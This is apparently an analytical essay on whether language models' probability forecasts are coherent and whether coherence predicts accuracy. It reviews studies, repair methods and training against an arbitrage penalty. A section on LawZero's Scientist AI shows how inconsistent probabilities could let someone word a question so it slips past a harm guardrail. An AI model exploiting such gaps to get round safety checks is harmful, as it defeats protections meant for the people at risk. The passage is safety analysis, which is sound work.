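The study tested eight models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. Most ran both with and without written reasoning, and each version counted as a separate forecaster. The researchers excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which left up to 14. The next table shows the correlation across forecasters between average arbitrage profit and Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass.

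| Rule | Market questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A and B) is within the Fréchet bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A or B) is at least the larger marginal and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
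| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The frequentist measure gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 for market questions and 0.66 for news questions. The paper's best-known result, a correlation above 0.9 for conditional probabilities, is the highest of 40 correlations (ten rules, two measures and two sets of questions). The correlation for the same rule was also high on the news questions, so the result probably isn't due to chance. But the correlations are imprecise because there were only about a dozen forecasters, several of them versions of the same model. Even if the forecasters were independent, the 95% interval around 0.49 would run from about −0.1 to 0.8.

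The last column suggests one reason why the rules differ. On the news questions, the three rules that a forecaster would break by always answering 50% have the three highest correlations. A forecaster who stays too close to 50% will break these rules and also get a mediocre Brier score, so the correlations may partly reflect excessive caution.

Consistency with the law of total probability may be a weak guide to accuracy because some of the paired questions seem barely related. In one set in the paper, models forecast whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. A model that treats the election as nearly irrelevant to the space industry can pass by giving nearly the same revenue forecast with no condition, given a Democratic win, and given a Democratic loss, however poor that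 forecast is.

These models are now far behind the best, so their failure rates are out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, which the researchers then considered one of the best reasoning models, failed on more than half the pairs of opposites. The method is less dated than the results. The researchers also published 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so that others could test coherence before the outcomes were known.

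### What happened when the researchers repaired the forecasts

If incoherence makes forecasts worse, removing it should improve them. The researchers tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that takes a question, generates related ones, and asks a model for the probability of each. It treats these probabilities as betting prices, calculates how a bettor exploiting their incoherence would move them, and returns the new price for the original question. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, so if a model gives 80% for the event and 60% for its opposite, the procedure returns about 62% for the event.

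They applied the procedure to GPT-4o mini for up to four rounds. Using all ten rules would have taken 49 model calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or nearly six million, for four, so they tried only a few rules. Here are the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule | Violation of the product rule | Average over ten rules | Brier score |
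|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing forecasts for opposites nearly eliminated violations of the rule that their probabilities sum to one, but it doubled violations of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs improved accuracy a little. The researchers concluded that the procedure doesn't reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on rules it wasn't using. That conclusion is fair, although in this table the Brier score and average incoherence over all ten rules improved or worsened together. Three repairs of one model are too few to establish a pattern.

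The failure with opposites is consistent with the theorem that, for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. The theorem concerns the total score over all the related questions, while the study scored only the original question. If the event in the example happens, moving its probability from 80% to 62% raises the squared error on the original question from 0.04 to 0.14. The squared error on the opposite falls from 0.36 to 0.14, so the total error falls. If a model's answers to negated questions are worse than its answers to the originals, a repair that combines them can easily make a good forecast less accurate.

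### Absurd dependencies that break no rule

Simple logical checks may also be too easy for newer models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on whether a more demanding outcome ever got a higher probability than a weaker one, and on whether mutually exclusive outcomes had probabilities that fitted together. Most models did very well on both, which leaves little room to rank them. (Asking each question in a separate conversation is harder, as the ForecastBench questions in *From Prompts to Posteriors* showed.)

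FutureSearch looks for forecasts that are logically consistent but implausible together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These probabilities are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5% chance that it will invade Austria.

Asking the agent more questions can turn such an absurdity into a contradiction. If the agent also gives a 5% chance of an invasion of Estonia, its answers are consistent only if the chance that Russia invades both Austria and Estonia is at least 4%. If the agent puts the chance of both at 1%, it has contradicted itself. FutureSearch doesn't need to ask the extra questions, because it has a model judge whether the original forecasts are plausible together.

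FutureSearch tested nine agents, each a frontier model that researched questions for several minutes using a frozen copy of the web. They all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions from BTF-3, the company's pastcasting benchmark. The reviewing model went through each agent's forecasts in date order, looked for themes on which they conflicted, and changed the probabilities to make them consistent. When revising a forecast, it could use only questions the agent might already have seen by that date. FutureSearch measured incoherence as the average change the review made per question, in percentage points.

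Among the nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less repair tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.85). The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least repair (0.96 points per question) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate.

That figure depends heavily on these two agents, which rank first and last on both measures. The rank correlation is 0.85 across all nine agents, but without these two it would be about 0.68, which could be chance with only seven agents. Several of the agents also share an underlying model. Opus 5's training data ran to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, so it could have included some of the answers. FutureSearch looked for signs of this and found none, but treats the result as provisional.

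The measure separated 26 of the 36 possible pairs of agents with statistical significance, while Brier scores separated 22. It is therefore more precise, but it doesn't necessarily measure accuracy. The average length of an agent's answers might separate even more pairs without measuring accuracy. The added precision is useful only if the measure ranks the agents in the right order, and Brier scores can't confirm much of that order. The four agents ranked behind Opus 5 had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting differences as small as 0.004, but no smaller, with BTF-3's predecessor, a set of 1,417 questions.

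The repaired forecasts give a more direct test. They were more accurate than the originals for all nine agents, though only four of the gains were statistically significant:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5, run with its vendor's software | 0.0017 |
| The other five | 0.0003 to 0.0014 |

The gains are small partly because most questions had no related questions to compare them with. On the forecasts that the review changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The gain also depends on the size of the probabilities. If the review changed the forecasts about Russia from 8% and 7% to 9% and 1%, and no invasion happened, their average Brier score would improve only from 0.0057 to 0.0041. But the review costs only a few dollars per benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the agents' research,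 according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*.

Agents whose forecasts moved more also tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this as a sign that inconsistent agents have more room to improve. But some correlation is unavoidable if the changes help at all, because an agent whose forecasts barely move can't improve much.

FutureSearch's explanation is that agents with a consistent view of the world forecast better, but the results could also arise because the reviewing model is itself a good forecaster. When it lowers the probability of an invasion of Austria, it uses information about Russia and Austria, and it might have made the same change if it had been given that forecast alone. The number of points by which it moves an agent's forecasts would then measure how far they are from its own, and a good reviewer's forecasts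 will differ most from those of the worst agents. Its changes would also improve the agents' forecasts, whether or not coherence matters. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review each forecast separately, or alongside unrelated ones, and comparing the gains in accuracy.

FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. *World Modeling*, part of its product documentation, says the review is on by default for the forecasts the company sells. FutureSearch also built both the benchmark and the measure. Its analysis is more credible because it reported the insignificant gains and its doubts about Opus 5, but the analysis can't replace an independent test with a different reviewer.

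### Is general ability behind both?

Better models may make fewer mistakes of every kind, including contradictions and bad forecasts. This could explain most of the correlations between coherence and accuracy across models, including the 0.91 in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return study. If so, making a model more coherent might not make it more accurate. Coherence could still help someone choose among existing models, as long as the correlation also holds for the next model.

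The 2024 study can be used to check roughly whether ability alone links incoherence to inaccuracy. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. If the ability that MMLU measures were the only link, the correlation between incoherence and Brier scores couldn't exceed 0.55 on market questions. It reached 0.85 with the frequentist measure of incoherence. But MMLU measures ability imperfectly, and the study could match MMLU scores to the forecasters only approximately. Brier scores also depend on how recent a model's training data is.

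Comparing answers from the same model controls for differences in ability between models. Potash found that larger coherence gaps were associated with larger forecasting errors within each of the seven models, though part of that association follows mathematically from how the gaps and errors are calculated.

Another approach is to train a model for accuracy and see whether it becomes more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The training rewarded accurate and well-calibrated answers but not coherence. The model's forecasts improved, and the researchers then tested its coherence on the questions that resolve by 2028. Its average arbitrage violation fell by 15% and its frequentist violation by 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and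 19%, but its detailed results support the smaller figures.) Arbitrage violations of the Fréchet bounds for "A and B" fell by 75%, but those for an event and its opposite rose by 46% even though the model had become a better forecaster.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, found a similar mismatch between systems. They built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which a computer could calculate every probability exactly, and tested four systems on them: the commercial model Jev; Kev, a 4-billion-parameter model built to choose among options; and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The table lists them from most to least accurate.

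| System | Average gap between P(A) + P(not A) and 1 | Average gap between two formats for the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.506 | 0.063 |
| Jev | 0.093 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after later training | 0.800 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-4B before later training | 0.116 | 0.214 |

Kev was the most accurate system, although its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 0.5 too much or too little. Its answers also agreed most across formats, while those of the least accurate system agreed least. A tester could therefore get opposite impressions of Kev from two reasonable coherence tests. The result shows that coherence on one rule does not guarantee accuracy, but it may not carry over to frontier models, because three of the four systems are small and none wrote out its reasoning before answering.

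Chen and Li also measured how much of a system's error such disagreements reveal. In one world, the correct probability was 0.694, and Jev gave 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in the other. Two answers that differ by 0.13 must be wrong by at least 0.065 on average. Jev's answers were wrong by 0.211 on average, so the disagreement revealed only about 31% of the error. Across the four systems, the share ranged from 11% to 52%. Comparing the two answers could not reveal the rest, because both answers shared it.

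The main difficulty with using coherence to judge long-range forecasts is that a single mistaken assumption can make them all wrong while leaving them consistent. A forecaster who expects cheap fusion power by 2035 might give consistent forecasts for electricity prices, gas exports and steel production, and be wrong about all of them. Reconciling the forecasts would only spread the assumption further. FutureSearch argues that a set of individually reasonable forecasts is unlikely to be coherent and wrong, because the errors would have to be coordinated, but a shared assumption can produce coordinated errors. Such assumptions have little time to go wrong over a few weeks, and all of the evidence linking coherence to accuracy comes from short-range questions or from problems whose answers were already known.

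## What do wrong dependencies cost in planning and advice?

One mistaken assumption can make a whole set of forecasts wrong, and one hidden cause can defeat several parts of a plan in the same way. Suppose a factory has two safeguards against a chemical leak, and each has a 10% chance of failing when the factory needs it. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

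0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055

or 5.5%. Dependence has the opposite effect on a chain of steps that must all succeed. Five independent steps with a 90% chance each all succeed 59% of the time. If one cause, such as the budget, decides the fate of all five, they succeed together 90% of the time.

The next table uses a simple model of the cases in between. Some of the time, a common cause makes all the parts work or all of them fail. The rest of the time, each part works or fails independently. The fraction of the time that the common cause decides the outcome equals the correlation between any two parts.

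| Share decided by a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail | Five steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Half | 5.5% | 5.05% | 75% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A planner who assumes independence will expect a third safeguard to cut the risk tenfold, but in the middle row it barely reduces it. The same planner will be too pessimistic about the five steps, so assuming independence isn't a cautious default.

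Treating related failures as independent can cost money. Suppose a leak would cost $1 million, and for $30,000 the factory could replace one safeguard with an equally reliable one that fails for unrelated reasons. If the true correlation is 0.5, the replacement lowers the risk from 5.5% to 1% and saves $45,000 on average. A planner who already believes the risk is 1% sees no reason to buy it, which leaves the factory $15,000 worse off on average. A planner who underestimated the correlation by 0.26, GPT-4o's average error in Gong and Castro Fernandez's study, would put the risk of a joint failure at 3.2%. This planner would also turn down the replacement, because it would appear to save only about $22,000.

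### Choosing the next test

Dependence also determines which question an investigator should ask next. A measurement helps identify a protein only if the result depends on which protein is being measured, and how much it helps depends on which candidates are still plausible.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* measured how much poor updating hurts such a search in two tasks. In Twenty Questions, models had up to 20 questions to identify an animal, and in ProteinWorld, they had six measurements to identify one of eight fictional proteins. The researchers compared each model with an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own questions and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

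Without reasoning, all five models did much worse than the ideal agent on both tasks. By the end, they gave the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower on average than the ideal agent did. Some of the weaker models gave the right animal almost no probability.

In an example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 96.7% for a protein called Xylocorein and 3.3% for one called Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, ranked the two correctly but gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. Those errors would make another test look more useful than it is. By the model's probabilities, a test that perfectly separated the two proteins would provide 0.94 bits of information, nearly as much as a fair coin flip. By the correct probabilities, it would provide only 0.21 bits, and the agent might do better to stop and save the money.

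Reasoning removed Gemma's shortfall in the simpler version of ProteinWorld and closed much of the gap in Twenty Questions. It was inefficient, though, since the models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

In the hard version, a protein's attributes depend on one another through formulas that make an exact solution impossible. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two measurements with the researchers' close approximation.

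| Protein | Correct (approximate) | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The "Reasoning only" figures came from a simulation that Gemini never ran. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it often replaced an attribute's range of possible values with the average, which ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, so a protein given zero probability stays at zero however strongly later measurements favour it. When it could use Python, Gemini matched the ideal agent.

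The 30-point gap comes partly from the model's bad arithmetic and partly from its evidence, because the ideal agent chose its own questions and often had better evidence. Giving the ideal agent the model's evidence and comparing their final probabilities would show how much each cause contributed. ProteinWorld is easier than most real planning in one respect, because the prompt states all the dependencies and the model only has to use them.

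### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Many AI agents split a problem among several models, or several calls to one model, and each may see only part of it. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), the question was which kind of AI company would have the largest US stock-market launch of 2026. Four models each received one of four categories, such as infrastructure or applications, and gave the probability that the winner would come from it. Exactly one category had to win, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 250%.

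Each answer was coherent by itself, because any single probability between 0 and 1 is. Kotawala proves that when a system divides questions among its components, coherent components guarantee a coherent system only if no logical rule connects questions answered by different components.

To find out how often this happens, Kotawala asked four models sets of related questions: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. He adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent, then assigned each question at random to one of the models and combined the answers. Any contradiction in the combined set therefore had to come from mixing answers from different models.

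| Relation between the questions | Combined answers incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| Two events and "A or B" | 43% |
| Two events and "A and B" | 33% |

These rates partly reflect how strict the rules are. Probabilities that must add up to exactly 100% will almost never do so when they come from different models, whereas "A and B" can take any value within the Fréchet bounds. The size of the error is more informative. With a stronger group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the sets with several outcomes were incoherent, but the average distance to the nearest coherent forecast fell by 39%. Using a single model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 shared the questions, 22% to 60% of the original distance remained, depending on the type of question.

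Random assignment only crudely approximates a real agent. In a small test where Claude Haiku chose which model should answer each question, all 20 sets were still incoherent, though their average distance from coherence halved. A frontier reasoning model that could consult the others before submitting its own numbers was coherent in all 200 trials, but it used nearly seven model calls per question.

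Kotawala then simulated bets on 1,770 sets of questions with known outcomes. The bettor divided a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to the combined probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with the nearest coherent ones raised the average log payoff by 0.115 nats per bet, roughly equivalent to placing 12% more money on the winning outcome.

Dividing a stake in proportion to the probabilities already makes them add up to 100%. Suppose the combined probabilities for four outcomes are 90%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Proportional betting puts 75% of the money on the favourite, while Kotawala's repair subtracts five points from each probability and puts 85% on it. Both bettors end up with coherent probabilities, so the difference in their winnings reflects which repair suited the data better, rather than the loss caused by incoherence. Nearly half the total gain came from bets on sets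 of this kind. When the bettor used a rule that was better at resolving contradictions, the gain from repairing the forecasts beforehand fell to 0.006 nats, which could be due to chance.

The loss also varied widely, averaging 0.22 nats in the least coherent quarter of cases and being too small to measure in the more coherent half. The second result was nearly guaranteed, because the repair hardly changed those forecasts.

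### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A contradiction in a model's stated probabilities won't affect its advice if the advice is based on something else. Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their separate decisions, using 200 cases from each of four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

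Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses some of them with it. If 45% of the diagnosed patients have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest, the model's decisions contain information missing from its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, though the amount was usually modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

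The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. In nine of the 16 combinations, higher stated probabilities clearly went with choices that suited sicker patients. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated this pattern.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, using an attribute of the patient that the prompt left out. The models typically violated the law by much more than a statistical baseline did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were not reliably the most coherent. A model can evidently make decisions that fit a stated probability even when that probability conflicts with its others, so coherence tests and decision tests can't replace each other.

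Other studies support a link between single probabilities and choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts for tasks they might fail, and found that their decisions to accept or decline were approximately rational, given the chances of success they stated. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision rule in different forms, such as "act above a probability of 33%" and "a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm". The most capable models responded similarly to the equivalent instructions, while weaker ones were much less predictable.

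Even correct probabilities can lead to bad advice if the model ignores what the user cares about. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues used models' diagnoses to infer how the models weighed different kinds of mistake. Many models were fairly consistent, but they were often poor at describing their own priorities or adopting a user's. If a user considers a missed disease ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should act on any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. A model that acts only above 30% will give this user the wrong advice about a patient with a 20% risk.

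All these decisions depend on one unknown event, so they don't show whether a model that recommends a second safeguard has considered how both safeguards might fail together.

### A safety proposal that relies on consistency

LawZero, a nonprofit, wants to base the safety of advanced AI on consistent probabilities. Its proposed system, called Scientist AI, combines a model that learns only to predict with ordinary software that decides what to do with the predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that systems trained to imitate people or win their approval can acquire goals nobody chose, and that a pure predictor is much less likely to do so.

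The system has three main parts:

- The Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so it can learn what people say without taking it as fact.
- The Explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for the evidence, including whether X is true. The system can answer a question directly or average the Predictor's answers over these explanations.
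- The guardrail estimates the odds of harm if the system releases an answer and if it stays silent. If releasing the answer raises the odds by more than a set amount, the system withholds it.

Training penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations, and the penalty disappears only when the Predictor matches the ideal Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues see this as a check on honesty, because a Predictor that falsely rated a dangerous action as safe would also have to assign false probabilities to the underlying explanations, and those should conflict with its answers to other questions.

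*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, calls for one correct probability for every question, according to the system's model of the world. An inconsistent Predictor would instead give answers that depend on how someone breaks the question down, as Potash points out. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system stays silent, and the guardrail blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds, which sets the limit at about 2%. Asked directly, the Predictor puts the chance of harm from releasing an answer at 1.5%. But it also gives a 5% probability that the user is planning an attack, with a 40% chance of harm if so and 0.5% if not. The average is

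0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%. The direct route releases the answer and the indirect route blocks it. Someone who controlled the wording of the question could look for a route that gets past the guardrail. Inconsistency would also weaken the check on honesty, because a small falsehood could hide among ordinary contradictions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real Predictor will never be exactly consistent, and their safety theorem allows for this. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in many related judgments, or by a very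 large amount. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

This argument has the same problem as the factory's safeguards. If ten judgments each have a 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but it can be as high as 10% when the errors share a cause. A gap in the training data could be such a cause, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, because it defines danger by what the ideal posterior would conclude from the same data. Another could be a misleading shortcut learned in training, which would raise C, a quantity nobody has measured.

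LawZero's design is still a set of requirements, so nobody can yet test how consistent the finished Predictor would be. Potash's results come from ordinary language models without this training, so they are weak evidence about the Predictor, which LawZero doesn't intend to build from such a model.

### When does a small error change a decision?

One might object that contradictions of a point or two hardly matter, since people rarely need such precise probabilities. A short calculation supports this. Suppose someone can pay c to prevent a loss of L that has a probability of p. Paying is worthwhile if p is greater than c/L. If they use the wrong probability, q, their decision changes only when c/L lies between p and q, and the mistake then costs at most |q − p| × L. If c/L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average cost is

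½ (q − p)² × L

With $1 million at stake, an error of two percentage points costs $200 on average. An error of 0.2 points, the typical size of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions about stocks, costs $2. An error of 20 points, typical of Mistral Small 3.2 in the same experiment, costs $20,000.

The objection therefore holds for most isolated decisions with small errors, but it fails in at least three situations. The first is a fixed threshold applied to many cases. If a hospital orders a scan whenever the estimated risk exceeds 10%, a two-point error can change the decision for every patient whose true risk is close to 10%. Each mistake may do little harm, but the hospital repeats it. When the threshold is part of a guardrail, users may also deliberately look for cases where the error changes the decision.

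Misjudging the probability of a rare joint failure is more serious, because preventing a disaster usually costs much less than the disaster itself. The calculation above assumed that c/L could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it always falls between 0 and 10%, an error in that range costs ten times as much on average. Mistaking the factory's 5.5% risk for 1%, an error of only 4.5 percentage points, would then cost about $10,000 per $1 million at stake.

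Small errors in the same direction compound over a long chain of steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan has a 60% chance. A model that estimates 97% for each step will put the plan's chance at 74%.

None of these mistakes requires a contradiction, so a company that repaired every contradiction in a model's forecasts could still make them all.

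Direct evidence of harm to users is missing. The proteins were fictional, Kotawala's bets were simulated, and no patient was treated based on the diagnoses that Yamin and colleagues collected. None of these studies followed people who acted on a model's advice about dependent events, or measured how often their decisions were close enough to a threshold for an error to change them. The solar-power experiment by Marcotte and colleagues does estimate how much profit an operator loses when a forecast leaves out dependence, but the profit was simulated and the forecast didn't come from a language model.

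## Can forecasts be repaired, or models trained, to be coherent?

Users can adjust a model's contradictory probabilities to make them agree, and developers can train the model to give more consistent ones. Either method also has to keep the forecasts accurate, because consistency alone is easy to achieve. For example, a forecaster who gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite is consistent on those questions.

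### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

The usual repair is projection, which replaces a set of probabilities with the closest coherent set. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) compares several definitions of "closest". One example uses the events rain, warm rain and cold rain.

Suppose a model gives these events probabilities of 50%, 33% and 2%. If every rainy day is either warm or cold, the last two should add up to 50%, but they add up to 35%. Projection by squared distance looks for the p₁, p₂ and p₃ that minimise

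(p₁ − 0.50)² + (p₂ − 0.33)² + (p₃ − 0.02)², subject to p₁ = p₂ + p₃

The solution splits the 15-point gap evenly, so each answer moves by 5 points. That more than triples the chance of cold rain, but measured by squared distance, the change is the same size as moving warm rain from 33% to 38%.

The binary KL divergence is more sensitive to changes near 0% and 100%. For a stated probability q and a repaired probability p, it is

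p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Its derivative with respect to p is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q. The best repair therefore lowers the log-odds of rain and raises those of the other two answers, all by the same amount. In this example, it divides the odds of rain by about 1.35 and multiplies the odds of the other two by the same factor.

| Event | Stated | Squared distance | KL divergence |
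|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 45% | 42.6% |
| Warm rain | 33% | 38% | 39.9% |
| Cold rain | 2% | 7% | 2.7% |

Each proper scoring rule has a matching distance, which is squared distance for the Brier score and KL divergence for the log score. Predd and colleagues proved that a repair using the matching distance improves the total score whatever happens. Here the squared-distance repair lowers the total squared error by 0.0075 whether there is warm rain, cold rain or no rain.

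Hess and Levine prove that the closest coherent set of probabilities is unique as long as some coherent set lies at a finite distance. This condition can fail when distance is measured by KL divergence. For example, if a model gives 0% to both an event and its opposite, every coherent set is infinitely far away.

Swapping p and q in the formula gives a third distance. If a model answers the same question twice, for example with 50% and 98%, KL divergence averages the log-odds and gives 87.5%, while the swapped version gives the plain average, 74%. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if each answer is a frequency from independent trials and answers based on more trials get more weight. A language model's "98%" doesn't come with a number of trials, so nobody knows how much weight to give it.

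The repair also depends on which questions are asked. In the rain example, suppose the tester also asks for the chance of no rain, and the model says 50%. That adds no information, but the squared-distance repair now counts the 50% twice and gives 47% for rain instead of 45%. Hess and Levine propose a fix for combining forecasts from several experts, each of whom is coherent. Their method compares the combined forecast with probabilities that follow from each expert's answers, and it gives each expert equal weight however many questions they answered. If a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds, adding that there is a 30% chance of a clear sky doesn't change the result.

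Hess and Levine also derive the shortest complete list of rules that a coherent forecast must obey. The coherent forecasts for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" fill a tetrahedron, with one corner for each of the four combinations of warm or not and rainy or not. Its four faces correspond to the four Fréchet bounds. In general, each face corresponds to a bet whose payout is never negative and is zero in as many outcomes as possible. A forecaster who never gives any of these bets a negative price is coherent. The list soon becomes too long to be practical, since six events and their 15 pairs already require 116,764 rules.

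### Repairs that spoil a correct answer

A projection uses only the stated numbers, so it may change correct ones along with wrong ones. Suppose the true probabilities in the rain example are 50%, 40% and 10%. The squared-distance repair brings the two wrong answers much closer to the truth but moves the correct one from 50% to 45%. The total error falls, as the theorem guarantees, but a user who only wanted the probability of rain gets a less accurate answer.

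Dragonevskiy tried projection on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers about 412 statements. Reconciling the answers to a statement and its negation raised the share of correct judgments from 52.7% to 61.2%. Reconciling the answers to different versions of the same question lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. That drop is small enough to be chance, and even a real drop would be consistent with the theorem, which concerns squared error. For example, if the model gives a true statement 55% in one version and 35% in the other, averaging gives 45% for both. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but both answers are now below 50%, so both count as wrong instead of just one.

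Similarly, ArbitrageForecaster made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rule it repaired but did not reliably improve accuracy. FutureSearch's reviewing model did improve accuracy, but it could use its own knowledge to decide which forecast to change.

### Training against a bettor

Training can in principle change what a model says before anyone needs to repair it. The simplest method is to penalise contradictions, but a model can avoid the penalty without learning anything about the world. A method by Burns and colleagues, which Hess and Levine extend, had to deal with this. It trains a small classifier to read a model's beliefs from its internal activations. If p and p′ are the classifier's probabilities for a statement and its negation, the method minimises

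(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term penalises incoherence. A classifier could minimise that term by giving 50% to every statement, so the second term rewards decisive answers. But a classifier that gives 100% to every false statement and 0% to every true one also gets a total of zero, the best possible score.

Dragonevskiy trained one group of Qwen models only to answer factual questions correctly. A second group had the same training plus a penalty for contradictions between a statement and its negation, or between two formats of the same question. The penalty equaled the profit a bettor could make from the contradiction. It cut the typical profit on new negation pairs from 0.331 to 0.003, but accuracy fell from 86% to 79% on new facts and from 95% to 70% on short chains of reasoning. Two of the four runs collapsed. Some collapsed models gave every statement about 50%, and others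 gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known, and trained ten models this way. A later experiment left out the penalty to measure the effect of the Brier score alone.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
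| Correct answers and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier score and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Models trained with all three parts were 84.8% accurate on new facts, slightly above the 83.2% of models trained only for correct answers. Eight of the ten runs were stable, and one of the other two narrowly missed the standard. Part of the improvement on negations came from the Brier score, but only the penalty reduced contradictions between formats.

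The Brier score may not fully explain the lack of collapse. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved several versions of each model during training and kept the best, judged partly by accuracy. This selection alone would hide some collapses.

The results carried over fairly well to other models. Phi-3.5 also became more coherent without losing accuracy, and it made few errors on a wording of "not" that was not in its training. Training was less stable for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Changing the relative weights of the penalty and the Brier score prevented this in four further runs.

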